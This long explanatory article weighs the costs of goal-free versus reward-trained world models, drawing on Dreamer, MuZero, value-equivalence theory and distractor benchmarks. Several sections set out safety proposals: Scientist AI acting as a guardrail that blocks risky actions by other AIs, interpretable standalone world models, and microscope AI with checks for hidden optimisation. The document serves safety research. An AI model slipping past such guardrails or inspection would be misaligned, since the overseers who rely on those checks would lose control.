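# Are goal-free world models too costly to compete with models trained for reward?

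## What are goal-free and reward-trained world models, and why does their relative cost matter?

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, usually in response to actions. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a small-scale model of reality in its head and tries out actions there before it takes them. Engineers now train neural networks to do something similar for game-playing programs, robots and video generators, though they disagree about what the networks should predict. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), found no consensus even on the definition of a world model.

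The disagreement is partly about how much a model can leave out. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. Developers train a goal-free world model only to predict observations, so no reward shapes what it represents. A decision-aware world model has a training loss that depends on how its predictions will help to choose actions, so it can ignore whatever doesn't affect those choices, which ought to make it cheaper. Some safety researchers still prefer goal-free models because a model without a goal may be less dangerous and easier to inspect. If goal-free models turn out to be very expensive, few developers are likely to choose them.

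### Basic terms, with a drive to work

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act from a numerical score. For a commuter driving to work, the state is everything that affects what happens next, including where the other cars are, how fast they are moving, how wet the road is, and whether the bridge two miles ahead is jammed. The driver sees only part of the state, called the observation. Turning the wheel, braking and taking an exit are actions. The reward is a number that scores each step, here −1 for every minute on the road. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "take the bridge unless the radio reports a jam".

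Value is the total future reward expected from a state under a given policy. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it, in slightly different notation, as

V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

where π is the policy, s₀ the present state, a₀ the first action, R the reward, T the last step, and E an average over everything that might happen. Suppose the commuter has reached the junction before the bridge. Crossing it takes 10 minutes on four days out of five and 30 minutes on the fifth, so the policy of always crossing has a value of −(0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30) = −14. The ring road always takes 16 minutes, which gives −16. The bridge is the better choice.

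That sum doesn't require a world model. A driver who has made the trip 200 times may have learned the two numbers, or just the habit of turning left, from experience alone. Researchers call such methods model-free. A model-based driver learns how traffic behaves and works out the numbers by imagining each route. An AI system can likewise search through imagined futures when it has to decide, or it can practise inside the model beforehand to train a policy that later acts without searching.

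In the post *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, uses driving to illustrate what a model can leave out. An AI that learned only to drive would discard all data about planes in the sky. It would learn to notice heavy clouds, because clouds go with rain and rain changes how the car handles. A goal-free model of the same road has no basis for discarding the planes.

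### The range between predicting everything and predicting reward

At one end of the range, the network reconstructs whatever it observes. The standard example is Dreamer, a family of agents that learn by practising inside a world model. An encoder compresses each image into a latent state, a list of numbers that represents the situation. A recurrent network carries memory forward and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. A decoder turns the latent state back into an image. The reconstruction loss penalises errors in the reconstructed image, and a second term penalises the difference between the latent state the network predicted before the image arrived and the one it computed afterwards.

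The weakness of this method is what Murphy calls objective mismatch. Training scores the model on its images, but the user cares about the resulting actions. A network too small to capture everything may lower its error most by getting large, regular backgrounds right. On the commuter's road, for example, a distant cyclist takes up a few pixels in a frame that is mostly tarmac and sky.

One remedy is to remove the decoder. In a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, the network predicts the latent state of the next observation without reconstructing the observation itself. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, LeCun argues that reconstructing pixels wastes capacity on irrelevant details of appearance. The Shanghai team agree that exact pixels should not be the final aim, but they value reconstruction as a way to find out what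 the compressed state has lost. Training without a decoder can also fail if the encoder maps every image to the same constant, which makes the next latent state easy to predict but useless. Developers prevent this collapse by taking the prediction target from a slowly changing copy of the encoder, or by adding loss terms that force latent states to vary. Even then, Zhu warns, a goal-free model may keep features that are easy to predict and lose ones that matter for control.

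The developer introduces reward by adding a reward predictor, a small network that estimates the reward from the latent state. If the predictor's errors flow back into the encoder, the encoder changes to make reward easier to predict, and the world model becomes decision-aware. If the developer blocks that flow, the predictor uses the latent state without changing how the encoder produces it, and the world model stays goal-free. In Dreamer agents trained on a task, the errors normally reach the encoder. TD-MPC2, an algorithm for continuous control, has no decoder, and its loss adds up the errors in predicting the next latent state, the reward and the value.

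MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, goes further. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained three connected functions together:

- a representation function, which turns past observations, such as the Go board or the Atari screen, into a hidden state;
- a dynamics function, which takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a reward and the next hidden state;
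- a prediction function, which reads a policy and a value from each hidden state.

During training, MuZero's model was unrolled for five steps along a recorded game. The loss compared its predicted rewards with the actual rewards, its policy with the one a tree search produced, and its predicted value with the return that followed. The loss had no term for predicting the screen, so the hidden state need not match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the board. This makes MuZero a value-equivalent model, which only has to yield the same value calculations as the real environment. In the commuter example, such a model could consist of the numbers −14 and −16, without representing the bridge.

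Some recent work uses models that predict reward without predicting the environment, so they hardly count as world models. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) describes "world reward models" for AI agents that write machine-learning programs. Before a program runs, the model estimates the reward it will earn, based on what it has learned from the results of earlier programs.

A theorem in *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) orders much of this range. It shows that a latent state sufficient to predict the next observation and the expected reward is also sufficient to predict its own successor, and that a latent state sufficient to predict its own successor and the reward is sufficient for the optimal values. The reverse implications do not hold. In the ideal case, then, a model that predicts everything has all the information a decision-maker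 needs, and more. Any disadvantage must come from limits on data, computation or network size, which is why relative cost matters.

### Three routes by which reward can shape a model

Reward affects a world model most directly through the training loss, which is the route the range above covers. It can also act through the data collected and the developer's choice of what to model.

Even a network trained only to reconstruct its observations will have gaps in what it learns wherever the policy that gathered its data never went. MuZero's data come from its own games, in which the search steers towards high scores, so reward shapes both its data and its loss. Reward can instead shape the loss but not the data, as when a developer uses a fixed log of random driving to train a model that predicts only arrival times. Data selection also affects how fast a model learns, and the writer Gwern Branwen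 has claimed faster learning as one advantage of agents over passive tools.

The developer's choices, such as which sensors to record, which variables to include and how heavily to weight each error, are harder to see. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a choice can amount to a preference. On its account, a classifier that learns by ordinary likelihood has no goal, but one that artificially gives one class twice the weight of another has a preference. By that standard, a driving model whose loss counts errors about pedestrians double is not strictly goal-free, even though it was trained without a reward signal.

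A model can therefore be goal-free on one route and not on another. Dreamer 4, the most recent version that Murphy covers, is an example. Its developers trained the world model on 2,500 hours of video of people playing Minecraft, labeled with key presses and mouse movements but not rewards, so reward did not affect the loss. It probably did affect the data, since people who play Minecraft spend their time on things that matter in the game. The developers also chose the game. They used Minecraft rewards only after this stage, to train a policy inside the finished model.

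Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, separated the loss from the data more cleanly. They gave Dreamer agents 24 different intrinsic drives in place of a task. One was curiosity, which in its simplest form rewards the agent for reaching states that a predictive model gets wrong. During this phase, task reward updated neither the world model nor the exploring policy. They also stopped the drives from altering the world model's loss, so each drive could shape the model only through the experience it collected. The choice of drive still changed how well the model supported later tasks, which is good evidence that a drive can affect a world model through the data alone. The exploring policy in this set-up is still trained to seek novelty or surprise, but the world model that learns from its data has only a prediction loss.

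### What safety researchers expect from goal-free models

Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI. Its world model generates causal theories that explain a set of observations and weighs the theories by probability. A separate inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals, so they design the system to have very limited means of action and no goals. They expect the training objective to help because it has one correct probability for every query, so a system that fully meets it has no freedom to pick an answer for its effect. They would use the system to speed up research and as a guardrail that estimates the harm from another AI's proposed action and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

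Ruthenis wants a "standalone" world model, with no agent on top of it. In *Research Agenda* (2025), safety mainly means that the model is not part of a superintelligent agent and does not simulate one. Interpretability means that the model is written in a symbolic language, so reading it would be like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together. People could then extract the knowledge they need to solve the alignment problem or get around it. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* adds another use. Developers could discard everything in an advanced AI except its world model, locate a concept such as human values inside it, and train a new policy aimed at that concept, which would not inherit the old policy's goals.

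Microscope AI, an idea that goes back to the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, gives the model a smaller role. Hubinger (2020) describes the procedure in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. Developers train a predictive model on data they want to understand, and use transparency tools to check that it performs no optimisation of its own. They then extract what it has learned and use that knowledge to guide human decisions. Because developers aren't trying to build an agent, many of the worries about agents that pursue the wrong objective no longer apply.

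These plans depend on the model containing knowledge that nobody marked as useful in advance. An inspector cannot learn about planes from a model that left them out to save capacity. Replacing the goal-free model with a reward-trained one that needs fewer resources could therefore remove some of the knowledge the safety plan was meant to use.

### Which costs count

The competitiveness cost of a safer design is the money, time or performance a developer gives up by choosing it. Hubinger defines training competitiveness as whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished product would do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. He considers both as necessary as safety, because a safe proposal makes no difference if it is too uncompetitive for anyone to use.

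A design that is competitive to train may still not perform competitively. In 2020, Hubinger thought that training strong predictors for microscope AI would probably be competitive, given the success of the language model GPT-2, though he left open the cost of extracting knowledge from them. He worried more about performance. Better-informed humans might be enough for a small number of important decisions, such as a chief executive's, but they would not be enough for fine motor control or for routine decisions too numerous to pay a person to make.

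Either kind of model could turn out to be cheaper to train. Hubinger points out that full-scale reinforcement learning could be much more expensive than language modelling, because the agent has to gather its own data and learns little from each piece. Zhu notes that, for robots, passive video is far more abundant than recordings with action labels. A goal-free model may need more data to reach a given level of performance on one task and still cost less overall if that data is almost free.

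It therefore matters which resource a reported saving refers to. Sample efficiency is performance per unit of experience collected from the environment, and compute efficiency is performance per unit of computation, in training or in use. Improving one does not necessarily improve the other. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one version of MuZero on 20 billion frames of Atari play. Another version, MuZero Reanalyze, used 200 million frames and re-ran its search on old games to get fresh training targets. Both took 12 hours and one million training steps, so the hundredfold cut in experience did not shorten training. The median score was 2,041% of the human level for MuZero and 731% for MuZero Reanalyze. Such a cut is much more useful to a developer who must collect experience by driving real cars than to one with a fast simulator.

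Model size and the computation needed to run a model also affect performance competitiveness, since a planner runs its model many times for each decision. MuZero ran 800 simulations for every search in board games. In Go, it used less computation per simulated position than its predecessor AlphaZero, with 16 network blocks against 20, and played slightly better, even though AlphaZero had the exact rules. Murphy notes that Dreamer 4's more powerful world model is slower to sample from than those of earlier Dreamers. Reconstruction need not slow a system down in use, however. Earlier Dreamer agents predict the future in latent states, and their policy takes those states as input, so the decoder adds computation during training but can be switched off afterwards.

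## How does training for reward save data and computation?

Every world model with limited parameters and data makes mistakes, and the training loss influences where they occur. A decision-aware loss allows mistakes that don't affect the choice of action, which can reduce the number of parameters and the amount of data the model needs. However, a reward gives the network far less information per step than an image does.

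### Better prediction can go with worse control

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the conflict between predicting well and acting well. They studied PETS, a standard method that learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. PETS uses its model to simulate many action sequences, then carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. Training maximises likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the transitions in its data, and only the planner uses reward.

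Models with higher likelihood do not always earn more reward when used for control. Lambert and colleagues compared likelihood and reward for 1,000 models of cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole, and 2,400 models of half cheetah, a simulated running robot. Reward tended to rise with likelihood on data from expert runs, but they found no clear trend on data that covered the whole range of states.

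They also took a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176, out of a maximum of 180, and searched for changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. That layer holds about 1% of the parameters. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that a high likelihood doesn't rule out a bad model, but not how often normal training produces one, because they were deliberately looking for one.

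Planning can make such errors more harmful than their average size suggests. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* that a planner searches for actions with high predicted reward, so it tends to find actions whose reward the model overestimates. They also argue that objective mismatch has recurred in video-generating world models, because developers often score these models on how realistic the video looks. For example, a model can generate realistic video of traffic but wrongly predict what happens when the driver brakes.

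Objective mismatch also increases the amount of data an agent needs. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) calls this particularly concerning, since saving experience is a main reason to use a world model. When Lambert and colleagues added up to 20,000 irrelevant transitions to the cart-pole data, the agent learned more slowly. When they instead gave errors more weight the closer they were to an expert's path, the agent did better with small datasets. This method isn't practical, because it requires the expert's path in advance. Models trained only on points very near the path did worse, because the planner strayed from it.

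Developers of goal-free models can fix some of the mismatch without using reward. A model trained to predict one step ahead has to run for many steps during planning, and the errors in each prediction carry over to the next. Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026), in *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, trained models on whole stretches of a trajectory, in one version by scoring the model's own chained predictions. Across 18 dynamical systems, this made long-range predictions more accurate than one-step training did. However, greater accuracy may not increase reward much. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of proposed remedies, cites evidence that improving model accuracy contributes less and less to performance.

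### Value equivalence

The reward-based remedies start from how a planner uses its model. Many planning methods work out values by repeating a calculation called the Bellman update. The planner begins with any guess v at how good each state is. For a policy π, the update replaces the guess for state s with

T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ]

where A is the action that π picks, S′ is the next state, r is the reward, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the planner repeats the update often enough, any starting guess converges to the true value of π. The model affects the result only through the reward and the average of v over possible next states. A model that gets those right is as good as the real environment for this calculation, even if it is wrong about individual outcomes.

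Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) turned this into a definition in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Two models are value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions, if they give the same Bellman update for every pairing of a policy and a function from those sets.

Which models are acceptable depends on the choice of functions. The commuter's bridge takes 30 minutes to cross one day in five, but a model in which it always takes 14 gives the right average, which is enough for a commuter who only wants to keep average travel time down. If the commuter must also catch a train that leaves in 20 minutes, the model must also be right about a second function, which is 1 for arriving in time and 0 otherwise. The bridge's true average on this function is 0.8, and the ring road, which always takes 16 minutes, scores 1. The 14-minute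 model gives both routes a score of 1, so it is no longer acceptable. A model in which the bridge takes 12 minutes on four days and 22 on the fifth is still wrong about the traffic but gives the right averages for both functions, though a third function could exclude it.

Adding policies or functions can therefore only shrink the set of acceptable models. With every policy and every function included, only the true environment remains. Grimm and colleagues also put a limit on how much freedom is left along the way. For an environment with |S| states and |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions leave a set of transition tables with at most

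|S| (|S||A| − mk)

dimensions, which are independent ways to change the table without changing any of the required updates. Four Rooms, a small grid world, has 68 states and 4 actions. Four policies, one for each action, are enough to cover everything the agent can do. Each new independent function then lowers the limit by 272, and 68 functions bring it to zero. A developer who needs the model for only a few policies and functions has many more models to choose from, and some of them may be much simpler.

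Likelihood training can miss the most useful of these models. In an example by Grimm and colleagues, an agent earns a reward of 1 each time it arrives in state 1. From there, action a leads back to state 1 with probability 0.6 and to state 2 with probability 0.4. Action b leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. States 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1, so a is the better action. The model can't represent this exactly because, for each action, it can adjust only the probability of state 2 and splits the rest evenly between states 1 and 3.

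Likelihood training sets the probability of state 2 correctly for both actions. That leaves a probability of only 0.3 for returning to state 1 under action a, compared with 0.4 under b, so the planner wrongly picks b. Training for value equivalence wrongly sets the probability of state 2 under a to zero, but this raises the probability of returning to state 1 to 0.5, so the planner correctly picks a.

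Value-aware losses apply the same idea to ordinary training. Value-aware model learning, or VAML, penalises the difference between the average value of the real next state and that of the predicted one. Since the true value function is unknown at the start, VAML uses the worst case over a family of candidates. A later version, IterVAML, uses the agent's current estimate. VaGraM, by Claas Voelcker and colleagues, stays closer to ordinary prediction. It multiplies the squared error in each state variable by the squared slope of the value function:

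loss = Σᵢ (∂v/∂sᵢ)² (ŝᵢ − sᵢ)²

where sᵢ is the true value of variable i in the next state and ŝᵢ the predicted one. If a variable has no effect on v, its slope is zero and errors in it cost nothing. The weights are only as good as the value estimate, so a poor estimate early in training can make the model neglect something important.

### Proper value equivalence and MuZero's loss

Value equivalence requires the developer to choose a set of functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removes that choice by requiring the model to match the result of many successive Bellman updates instead of one. As the number of updates grows, the result depends less on the starting function and approaches the policy's value. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value in the model as in the real environment.

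This requirement is looser. More than one model generally meets it, even when the set includes every policy, and a policy that is optimal in any of those models is also optimal in the real environment. Grimm and colleagues trained such a model for Four Rooms and plotted the paths an agent would take in it. Many of the steps were diagonal, which the real environment doesn't allow. The errors cancelled out, so every policy still had the correct value. A planner could rely on this model, but a person who inspected it to find out how the rooms work would wrongly conclude that agents can move diagonally.

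Guaranteeing an optimal policy is hard in practice because the model must match every deterministic policy, meaning every policy that always takes the same action in a given state. Four Rooms has 4⁶⁸ of them, or roughly 10⁴¹. Leaving out even one could break the guarantee if it were the only optimal policy.

MuZero makes do with much less. For a model unrolled from moment t of a recorded game, without access to later screens, its loss is (apart from a small penalty on large weights)

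L = Σ (k = 0 to K) [ ℓ_r(r_{t+k}, r̂_k) + ℓ_v(V_{t+k}, v̂_k) + ℓ_p(π_{t+k}, p̂_k) ]

where r is the recorded reward, the hats mark the network's reward and value predictions after k imagined steps, and p̂ is its predicted policy. The value target V adds up the recorded rewards over the next several steps and then adds an estimate of what follows. The policy target π is the share of visits that the tree search gave to each action. With K = 5, an error at the fifth step flows back through all the earlier ones, so the hidden state comes to carry whatever the later predictions need.

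Grimm and colleagues analysed a simplified version of this loss, without the policy term. Under a smoothness assumption, a low loss guarantees a small proper value-equivalence error, but only for the policy MuZero is currently following. To cover more policies, they stored past policies with their value functions and added a loss for matching those too. This improved the median score across 57 Atari games by a small but significant amount, with 500 million frames of training. The restriction to the current policy matters more when a planner evaluates policies that MuZero has not tried.

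### A corridor with a noisy screen

A small example shows how large the savings can be. An agent walks left or right along a corridor with 10 positions and earns a reward at the far end. A screen on the wall shows eight bits, each of which changes at random at every step, independently of the others. The screen has 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, so the corridor has 2,560 states. To reach the end, the agent only needs to know how its position changes.

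| Model | Table entries per action |
|---|---|
| Full transition table (2,560²) | 6,553,600 |
| Position separate, screen as one pattern (10² + 256²) | 65,636 |
| Position and each bit separate (10² + 8 × 2²) | 132 |
| Value equivalent, position only (10²) | 100 |

The first three models are goal-free and predict both the position and the screen. The value-equivalent model is 65,536 times smaller than the full table, but only about a quarter smaller than the model that treats each bit separately. The savings from training for reward therefore depend on how well the goal-free model can split the world into parts that change independently.

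The same is true of data. If an agent records 1,000 steps spread evenly over the corridor, it visits each position 100 times but each of the 2,560 full states only 0.4 times on average, so most rows of the full table would have no data. The factored goal-free model also has 100 visits for each position, so ignoring the screen gives the value-equivalent model no advantage over it in learning how position changes.

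*Proper Value Equivalence* proves that if part of the state has no effect on the value of any policy in the set, a model can give that part arbitrary dynamics and still be properly value equivalent. The theorem covers cases like this one, as long as no policy in the set responds to the screen. If the agent steps right only when the first bit is 1, the value of its position depends on that bit, and the 100-entry table is no longer enough.

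The table also understates the data and computation that both models would need in practice. The 132-entry model starts with the corridor already divided into position and bits, but a network that sees only pixels has to discover such a division. This may be hard in a real scene, where objects overlap and neighbouring pixels change together. The 100-entry model leaves out the screen because its designer already knows the screen is irrelevant. A network has to learn that from rewards, and the table doesn't include the experience this takes.

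### Tests with models that are too small

In 2020, Grimm and colleagues compared the two kinds of loss on models too small to represent everything. They collected a million transitions by acting at random, then used them to train one model to predict the next state and another for value equivalence. They built a policy from each model and ran it in the real environment. The tasks were Four Rooms, cart-pole and Catch, a game with 250 states in which a paddle has to meet a falling ball.

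To limit capacity in the two grid-based tasks, the researchers replaced each transition table with the product of two thinner ones, so that every transition passes through k intermediate groups of states. A full table for Catch has 62,500 entries per action. With k = 10, the two thinner tables have 5,000 in total. In cart-pole, the researchers restricted the layers of a neural network in a similar way.

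The value-equivalent models earned more reward in all the main comparisons on Catch and Four Rooms that used the values of actual policies, and their lead was largest under the tightest limits. They also did better in cart-pole. Since each pair of models had the same data and capacity, this is good evidence that training for value equivalence can get more reward from a small model. It is weaker evidence that such training saves data, because a million transitions is plenty for a task with 68 states.

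It is less clear how much of the gain came from reward. In the main Four Rooms tests, the functions to match were the exact values of randomly chosen policies, which Grimm and colleagues calculated directly. An agent learning from experience would have only estimates. In cart-pole, the functions were neural networks with random weights, so they did not depend on reward. The gain there came from fitting the model to the kind of value function the agent could represent, which still makes the loss decision-aware.

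### Tests with distracting backgrounds

Larger agents face the corridor problem when a video plays behind the scene they have to control. The usual test takes simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, where scores run up to 1,000, and replaces the plain background with footage of driving cars. The evaluation uses different videos from those used in training.

*DreamerPro* (Deng, Jang and Ahn, 2021) compares Dreamer with two decoder-free agents on six such tasks, with a million training steps on each. The paper's own agent, also called DreamerPro, sorts observations into clusters and predicts the cluster instead of the pixels. The other, Temporal Predictive Coding (TPC), learns to tell the right next observation from wrong ones. With video backgrounds, Dreamer averaged 62 points over the six tasks, TPC 453 and DreamerPro 562. With plain backgrounds and a harder version of one task,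 Dreamer averaged 774, TPC 625 and DreamerPro 857.

Dreamer's world model was also learning to predict reward, so these results don't show a failure of goal-free training. They compare reconstructing images with learning from them in other ways. Deng and colleagues raised the weight of the reward loss to 1,000 for all three agents in the video tests, but Dreamer, which also had to reconstruct the traffic, still did poorly.

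Burchi and Timofte (2024), in *MuDreamer*, gave reward a larger role. Their agent has no reconstruction loss, and its world model learns to predict rewards, values, whether the episode continues, and the agent's last action. They tested it on 20 tasks with video backgrounds, where a random policy scored 47.9. All four agents in the table predict reward.

| Agent | Reconstructs images | Other main training signal | Mean score with video |
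|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Yes | None | 83.6 |
| TPC | No | Telling observations apart | 372.8 |
| DreamerPro | No | Clusters of observations | 445.2 |
| MuDreamer | No | Values and past actions | 517.0 |

The largest increase in the table, from 83.6 to 372.8, comes with removing reconstruction. We can't credit value prediction alone for MuDreamer's further lead over DreamerPro, because MuDreamer also predicts actions, which requires no reward. When Burchi and Timofte removed each signal in turn on plain backgrounds, the mean score fell by similar amounts, from 784.7 to 628.8 without value prediction and to 648.0 without action prediction.

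Several goal-free signals help with distractions. *Contrastive World Models* (2026) describes a decoder-free agent that matched Dreamer on plain backgrounds and did far better on every task with natural video. *TaskSense* (2026) keeps the decoder but reconstructs only the regions selected by an attention mechanism, which is guided by action prediction. It consistently beat DreamerV3 on a benchmark with visual distractions. In *Segment to Focus* (2026), a model with an ordinary reconstruction loss used capacity to track the distracting video. When the loss applied only inside a mask, the model reconstructed the agent sharply and blurred the rest.

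Goal-free training signals need a proxy for relevance, and the proxy can be wrong. *CF-JEPA* (2026) separates what the agent can control from what it can't and assumes that distractions belong to the second group. The paper reports that this works for background noise but not for something that blocks the view of the task.

In *StarWM*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2026) tested how much reward adds in such cases. Their model reconstructs only the regions that an attention module selects. In the standard, goal-free version, the module learns from action prediction, which favours things the agent moves, and from a second signal, which favours things that stay consistent over time. Another version adds reward prediction. In the Reacher task, an arm has to touch a target that stays still, so action prediction doesn't pick it out. When the frames of the background video came in random order,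 the target was the most consistent thing in view, and the goal-free version scored 690, against 657 with reward. When the video played in its normal order, the background was consistent too and drew attention away from the target. The goal-free version then scored 391, against 789 with reward.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model can't learn from observations alone whether something predictable but uncontrollable matters for the task. They call their standard version reward-free, but the underlying Dreamer model is trained with a reward loss in both versions. The gap between 391 and 789 therefore measures what reward adds to attention, and a fully goal-free model might have done worse.

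The savings in computation come mostly from dropping the decoder, whether or not training for reward replaces it. Burchi and Timofte trained MuDreamer for a million steps of the Walker Run task in a little under 14 hours on one graphics card, compared with 15 hours for DreamerV3. MuDreamer has 15.3 million parameters, and DreamerV3 has 17.9 million. The agent in *Contrastive World Models* was also substantially faster per training step than Dreamer, with an encoder and dynamics model the same size as Dreamer's.

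### Reward is a thin signal

A reward is one number per step, and in many tasks it is nearly always zero. A 64 × 64 colour image, the size that Dreamer agents typically use, contains 12,288 numbers. Even if most of them are irrelevant, they give the network something to learn from before the agent has earned any reward.

In the corridor, an agent that starts at the near end and moves at random needs 90 steps on average to reach the reward, if stepping into the end wall leaves it where it is. Until then, a model that always predicts zero reward fits the data perfectly, so reward provides no training signal for representing position or anything else. Over those 90 steps, a goal-free model receives 90 position readings, which are enough to start learning how the corridor works, along with 720 random bits that don't help it predict what comes next.

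For this reason, Deng and colleagues think learning a representation from reward alone is usually very slow. The MuDreamer ablations support this view. With both value and action prediction removed, the world model learned only from rewards, episode endings and its own next latent state, and its mean score on plain backgrounds fell to 505.4. DreamerV3, which has a reconstruction loss, scored 739.6 on the same tasks. When the background has little irrelevant detail, the extra information in the pixels seems to be worth more than the capacity it takes up, though ablations that block one signal at a time inside Dreamer test this more directly.

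MuZero's other two targets make up for some of this. The value target spreads information about a distant reward over all the steps that lead to it. The policy target has a number for every possible action, up to 362 per position in Go, and MuZero can produce it by searching before it has won a game. But early in training these targets come from a poor model and contain many errors, whereas a recorded image is a correct target from the first step.

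Developers have responded by adding back some prediction of observations. EfficientZero, a successor to MuZero, added a loss that trains the model to predict the latent state of the next observation. According to Burchi and Timofte, this improved its performance with limited data. The loss doesn't depend on reward, so part of this leading reward-trained agent's sample efficiency comes from a goal-free signal.

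## How large is the measured gap when there is one task?

On a single task, the size of the gap depends on what researchers compare. When they stop reward from shaping one agent's world model, its scores barely change on most tasks. When they also keep reward out of data collection, the agent still does well on simple robot tasks but reaches only about half the usual score in a more complicated game. Comparisons between complete agents show larger gaps, some in favour of each side, but those agents also differ in size and in how they search and reuse old data.

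### Blocking reward inside one agent

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) tested the gap most directly in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*. They used the agent DreamerV2, whose world model learns to reconstruct the screen, predict the reward and predict whether the game will end. In one test they stopped the reward predictor's errors from reaching the model's latent state, so that reward no longer shaped it. In another they blocked the image reconstruction errors instead. They trained a separate agent on each of 55 Atari games for 200 million frames, or about 40 days of continuous play.

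| DreamerV2 world model | Games better | Games worse | Games tied | Median score (% of professional player) | Mean score (% of world record, capped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | – | – | 164 | 25 |
| Reward errors blocked | 15 | 22 | 18 | 168 | 24 |
| Image errors blocked | 3 | 51 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

A tie means the two scores were within 5% of each other. The last column caps each game at 100% of the human world record, so a few very high scores can't dominate the average.

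Blocking the image errors severely hurt the agent's performance, while blocking the reward errors made little difference. If reward had no effect on the model and each of the 37 untied games were a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 15 would occur about one time in three.

One average, the uncapped mean relative to the professional player, does favour reward. It fell from 1,133% to 618% when the researchers blocked the reward errors. But this mean depends heavily on a few games, such as James Bond, where the professional did badly and an agent can score many times higher. It also fell to 595% when they removed layer normalisation, a technical detail of the network, though removing it barely changed the other averages. The drop is therefore weak evidence that reward helped across the games in general.

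Some ordinary design choices mattered much more than reward. Replacing the discrete variables in the latent state with continuous ones cut the capped score from 25% to 19%. The score fell to 16% when the researchers removed KL balancing, which trains the model's predictions to match its latent states faster than it trains the latent states to match the predictions.

Reward-trained models can work, even though DreamerV2 collapsed without image errors. MuZero Reanalyze has no image loss either, and it did far better with the same number of frames. It also has value and policy targets, whereas DreamerV2 without image errors learned only from rewards and game endings, in a network designed around reconstruction. The experiment is therefore a good measure of what reward adds to a working goal-free model, but a poor one of how well a model can do on reward alone.

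Hafner and colleagues suggest that some games improved without reward because a latent state that isn't fitted to past rewards may generalise better to new situations, but they didn't test this. Reconstruction seems to have hurt in Video Pinball, where they report that DreamerV2 fell behind agents that don't use a world model, possibly because the ball occupies a single pixel and so contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction loss. This may not be a permanent weakness of reconstruction. DreamerV3, which also reconstructs the screen, later scored 940,631 on Video Pinball, compared with 775,304 for MuZero, though its model was ten times the size of DreamerV2's and its loss included values.

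Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, ran the equivalent test on DreamerV3 with 14 tasks from several domains. This time they blocked either the errors from both reward and value prediction or the errors from image reconstruction, and found that DreamerV3 depends mostly on reconstruction. Their earlier preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), adds that reward and value errors improved performance further on some of the tasks.

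In all these tests the agent still collected its data in pursuit of reward. Its policy learned from the reward predictor, and as the policy improved, the agent collected more data from the parts of the game that matter for the score. These experiments therefore test only whether the world model needs reward in its training loss. Some information about reward may still have entered that loss, because DreamerV2 kept learning from game endings, and a game often ends because the player has lost.

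The DreamerV2 counts also describe agents at the end of a long run. If reward helped the model learn faster in the first few hours of play, the two versions could still have tied by 200 million frames.

### Keeping reward out of the data as well

In their experiments with intrinsic drives, Keller and colleagues also kept task rewards from influencing which data the agents collected. As the agents explored, a separate predictor learned from any task rewards they came across, and a separate policy trained on those predictions inside the world model. The researchers tested this task policy before it had collected any data of its own, and compared its score with that of an agent trained on the task in the usual way.

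They first ran DreamerV3 agents on 25 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with a million steps of exploration for each. The agents used the 12-million-parameter version and received body-state inputs, such as joint positions, instead of images. With many of the drives, the task policy performed as well as the agent trained on the task. So for simple robots, a model can support good control even if reward played no part in its loss or in collecting its data.

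This result has two limits. The researchers averaged over tasks with an interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, so a drive could reach 100% and still fail on several tasks. A million steps is also a lot of training for these robots. Other researchers test sample efficiency on the same suite with 50,000 to 200,000 steps, and a model that catches up by a million may have been well behind at 100,000.

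Craftax was much harder. In this game, the agent gathers resources and crafts tools, and it earns reward for achievements, some of which depend on earlier ones. The agents saw only images and explored for 5 million steps. Each used either the 200-million-parameter version of DreamerV3 or one of two decoder-free versions of Dreamer from 2026. The best combination reached 51% of the score of an agent trained on the task. DreamerV3, which reconstructs images, generally did better than the other two.

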